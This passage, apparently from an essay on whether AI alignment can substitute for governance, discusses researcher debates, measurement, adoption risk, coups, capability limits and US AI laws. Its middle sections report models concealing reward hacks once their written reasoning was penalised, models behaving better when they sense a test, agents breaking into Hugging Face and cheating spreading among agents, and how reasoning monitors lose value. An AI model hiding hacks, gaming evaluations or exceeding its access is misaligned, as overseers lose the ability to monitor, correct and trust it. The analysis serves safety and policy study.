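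Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that hardly anyone in his field believes alignment techniques are enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, had even moved from technical work to governance. Casper answered that many researchers act as if techniques were enough, whatever they say. Byrnes thought this was circular, since people who work on alignment naturally spend their time on it. Another commenter did technical work because they were good at it, but gave almost all their donations to governance. Byrnes seems right that few alignment researchers expect their work to replace governance, though Casper may be right that AI companies find it convenient to present safety as a technical problem that they are best placed to solve.

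Casper and Byrnes disagree more seriously about whether the world needs better alignment. Casper thinks it more likely than not that present techniques are good enough. Byrnes expects future systems to be much harder to align, and thinks people would run them anyway because they would be profitable. He compares alignment to the equipment of high-security biology laboratories, which somebody has to invent and somebody else has to get laboratories to use. The incidents of 2026 favour Byrnes's view that better alignment is needed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had one such incident during its own testing, states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "alignment is not solved".

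One commenter on the essay defended something close to the claim that alignment will make governance unnecessary. The commenter argued that people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter, so today's institutional difficulties will soon be obsolete if humanity aligns or controls AI far more capable than itself. Casper suspected that this assumed a small group would take over, which the commenter denied. The argument is reasonable for problems where both sides would accept a deal but cannot find or check one. Greater intelligence helps less when people want incompatible things. The commenter also expected a critical period of up to a few decades, and somebody would have to govern AI until it ended. This supports only the much weaker claim that governance will be temporary.

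### Can anyone measure success?

Doctors can use a blood test to confirm that penicillin has worked, but developers have no comparable test for alignment. They mostly rely on what a model does in evaluations and on its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

A mistake at Google shows how misleading written reasoning can become. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

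- Words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of hacks that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked the words alone would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the rise in unmentioned hacks. The run was small and Google did not use it for any product, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. Google now cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in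 their reasoning.

Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. AISI and others find that advanced models often recognise that they are probably being tested (*evaluation awareness*), and they may then behave better than in ordinary use.

Researchers had hoped that *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, would get around both problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic already uses them in monitors for its working systems, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability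 team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Internal monitors may lose their value if developers train models against them, as happened with written reasoning at Google.

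The scoring method that Almudi and colleagues built from the Sarewitz–Nelson rules gives a rough idea of how much measurement matters. If someone rated alignment as medium on cause and effect, low on clear criteria and medium on its existing technical core, it would score 0.30, the same as antipsychotic drugs. If researchers then found a moderately good test of success and nothing else changed, the score would rise to 0.50, the minimum for support.

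### Who has to adopt it

Even a technique that works has to reach the developers who are least careful. Suppose there are 20 independent developers and each has a 2% chance of causing a serious failure over some period. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ = 33%

Now suppose that a new alignment technique cuts a developer's risk by nine-tenths, to 0.2%.

| Who uses the technique | Chance of at least one serious failure |
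|---|---|
| Nobody | 33% |
| All 20 developers | 4% |
| 15 developers, while five stay at 2% | 12% |
| 19 developers, while one stays at 2% | 6% |
| 19 developers, while one reckless developer has a 20% risk | 23% |

One ordinary laggard adds little to the total risk, but one reckless developer accounts for most of it, so improving the technique for the other 19 would hardly help. To keep the total at 1%, each of the 20 developers would have to keep its own risk to about 0.05%.

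This arithmetic assumes that the 20 fail independently. If all 20 used the same technique and it had a hidden flaw, they might all fail together. The chance of at least one failure would then be lower than calculated, but the failure could be much worse.

The number of developers who matter also depends on how quickly others catch up with the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with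 models they kept private, so the true lead is probably longer. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a similar gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

A leading company that discovers how to align a dangerous new kind of model may have only a few months before others can build one. It could publish the technique, and most developers would probably use it if it was cheap. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove much of its alignment by training it further. Mozilla reports that the American government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

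Limiting powerful AI to one or two careful companies would reduce the number of developers who could fail. It would also give those companies, and any government that controlled them, a great deal of power.

### What perfectly aligned systems could still do

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), consider what a small group could do with that power. People who seize a country have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and some of those people refuse. AI could replace them. The essay describes three dangers:

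1. Leaders could staff armies and agencies with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
2. Someone inside a company could build secret loyalties into a model before the government or the public starts to use it.
3. A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

Alignment techniques would help against secret loyalties, because a good audit might find them. They do nothing against the first danger and could make it worse, since a perfectly obedient system would carry out any order. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, but someone then has to decide what counts as a coup and check that the company's own leaders have not built in an exception. The argument is strong, but it rests on reasoning about how power has worked, because nobody has carried out an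 AI-enabled coup. For example, the Soviet officer who recognised a false alarm in 1983 used his own judgement, whereas an automatic system built to pass such warnings on might have passed it on.

Human influence could also shrink without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work and a government comes to get most of its revenue from a few AI companies, it has less reason to listen to its citizens, as with governments that live on oil revenue. This could happen even if each replacement looks sensible to the firm or ministry that makes it and every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

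Some people with aligned AI advisers would probably see gradual disempowerment coming and vote to stop it. But a firm that keeps expensive human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, so a single firm can't avoid the problem just by recognising it. Rules that apply to all firms could help, although Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Their argument gives stronger support to the claim that aligning individual systems is not enough than to any particular form of governance.

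Cheating could also spread among AI agents that work together, because an agent that behaves well alone might copy a teammate that cheats and gets away with it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked in a group of hundreds, though that alone does not show that they learned to cheat from one another.

If cheating does spread this way, an agent could pass every test alone and still misbehave when working with other agents. The solution would be partly technical, since developers could test and train agents in groups. But agents from different companies increasingly work together, and no developer can test its agents against every other agent they might meet. These mixed groups would also need common standards and a rule about who is responsible when they cause harm, which no single developer could set.

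### A proposal to limit capability

Some AI companies now say that alignment will not be enough. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing that adequate safeguards are in place. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety and alignment grows. They want limits even on a perfectly aligned system because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

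This would be a holding measure, like a lockdown before a vaccine. It could also encourage companies to develop the missing technology. A company that is not allowed to build a stronger model until its monitoring improves has a good reason to improve its monitoring, just as limits on CFCs gave DuPont a reason to finish developing substitutes.

Any such limit needs a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of its training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests this on its own private code and reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

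perplexity = e^loss

At the time of GPT-3.5, the loss was about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. On average, the model was as uncertain about the next fragment of code as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. By the time models began to solve open mathematical problems, the loss was about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and two objections. The first was that each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. The second was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards *reinforcement learning*, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers, and Kaplan thought this might be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models show how capability can grow at that later stage. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127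 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 gained its extra ability after pretraining. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers had the same flaw as a limit on pretraining, because it did not limit warheads.

Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman had backed independent auditors in September, but the November essay names no outside body to check compliance. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". But as long as each company measures itself with a private test, its rivals and the public have little reason to trust the result.

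### Laws and bills

Governments have gone further than the companies in some respects. Three American states have laws on advanced AI, and members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026. The details below on Congress come from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), those on New York and California from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and those on Illinois from the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

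| Law or proposal | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
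| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Proposed | A federal regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capability grows |

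The state laws mainly make developers disclose what they are doing. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any such developer's revenue. A fine that small will not change a large company's plans, though publicity might. All three federal proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Whether federal law should override state law is disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than passing nothing.

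The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would address the gap between a company's losses and everyone else's. In the earlier example, a company that had to pay for the whole $100 billion accident would have good reason to buy the $50 million safeguard, and a reason to invent a cheaper one. This incentive is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

Most of these laws also depend on progress in alignment. An auditor in Illinois can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but cannot certify that a model is aligned, because nobody knows how to measure alignment. Better techniques would make the audits more useful.

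### Costs, enforcement and how to stop

People who oppose limits on AI have three good arguments. The first is that delay may lead to deaths. If Amodei is even partly right about medicine, a year's delay to the most capable models could mean a year's delay to treatments that many people need. This is a strong objection to a general pause but a weak one to audits or incident reports, which take little time. A limit on the most dangerous abilities would fall in between. How much it delayed treatments would depend on whether medical researchers could do most of their work with models below the limit, which nobody knows yet.

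Enforcement is the second difficulty. An American law does not bind a Chinese developer, and the best open-weight model is Chinese. Raschka's figures suggest that if the leading companies stopped and everyone else continued at the leaders' earlier pace, open-weight models would catch up in about three months. They might take longer if their developers learn partly from the leaders. A few companies could still usefully pause for a few weeks to fix a particular fault, but a long pause would need an agreement between countries and a way to check compliance. The Montreal Protocol was enforced through a ban on trade in CFCs, and anyone could analyse air samples to check compliance. Model weights are much easier to copy and hide than CFCs, so an AI agreement would probably have to start with the advanced chips used to train the largest models, which are easier to track.

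The third argument is that limits may outlast their purpose. Governments knew when to start lifting lockdowns because trials showed that vaccines worked. Alignment is so hard to measure that a trial is unlikely to show when a limit on AI is no longer needed. Officials could keep the limit for decades, as Japan kept its leprosy law, or drop it as soon as a convenient figure improves, as donors did with malaria. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would at least make someone defend it regularly. Renewal would be a better safeguard if legislators took advice from people with no stake in the decision. Japan's parliament relied on sanatorium directors when it renewed compulsory isolation in 1953.
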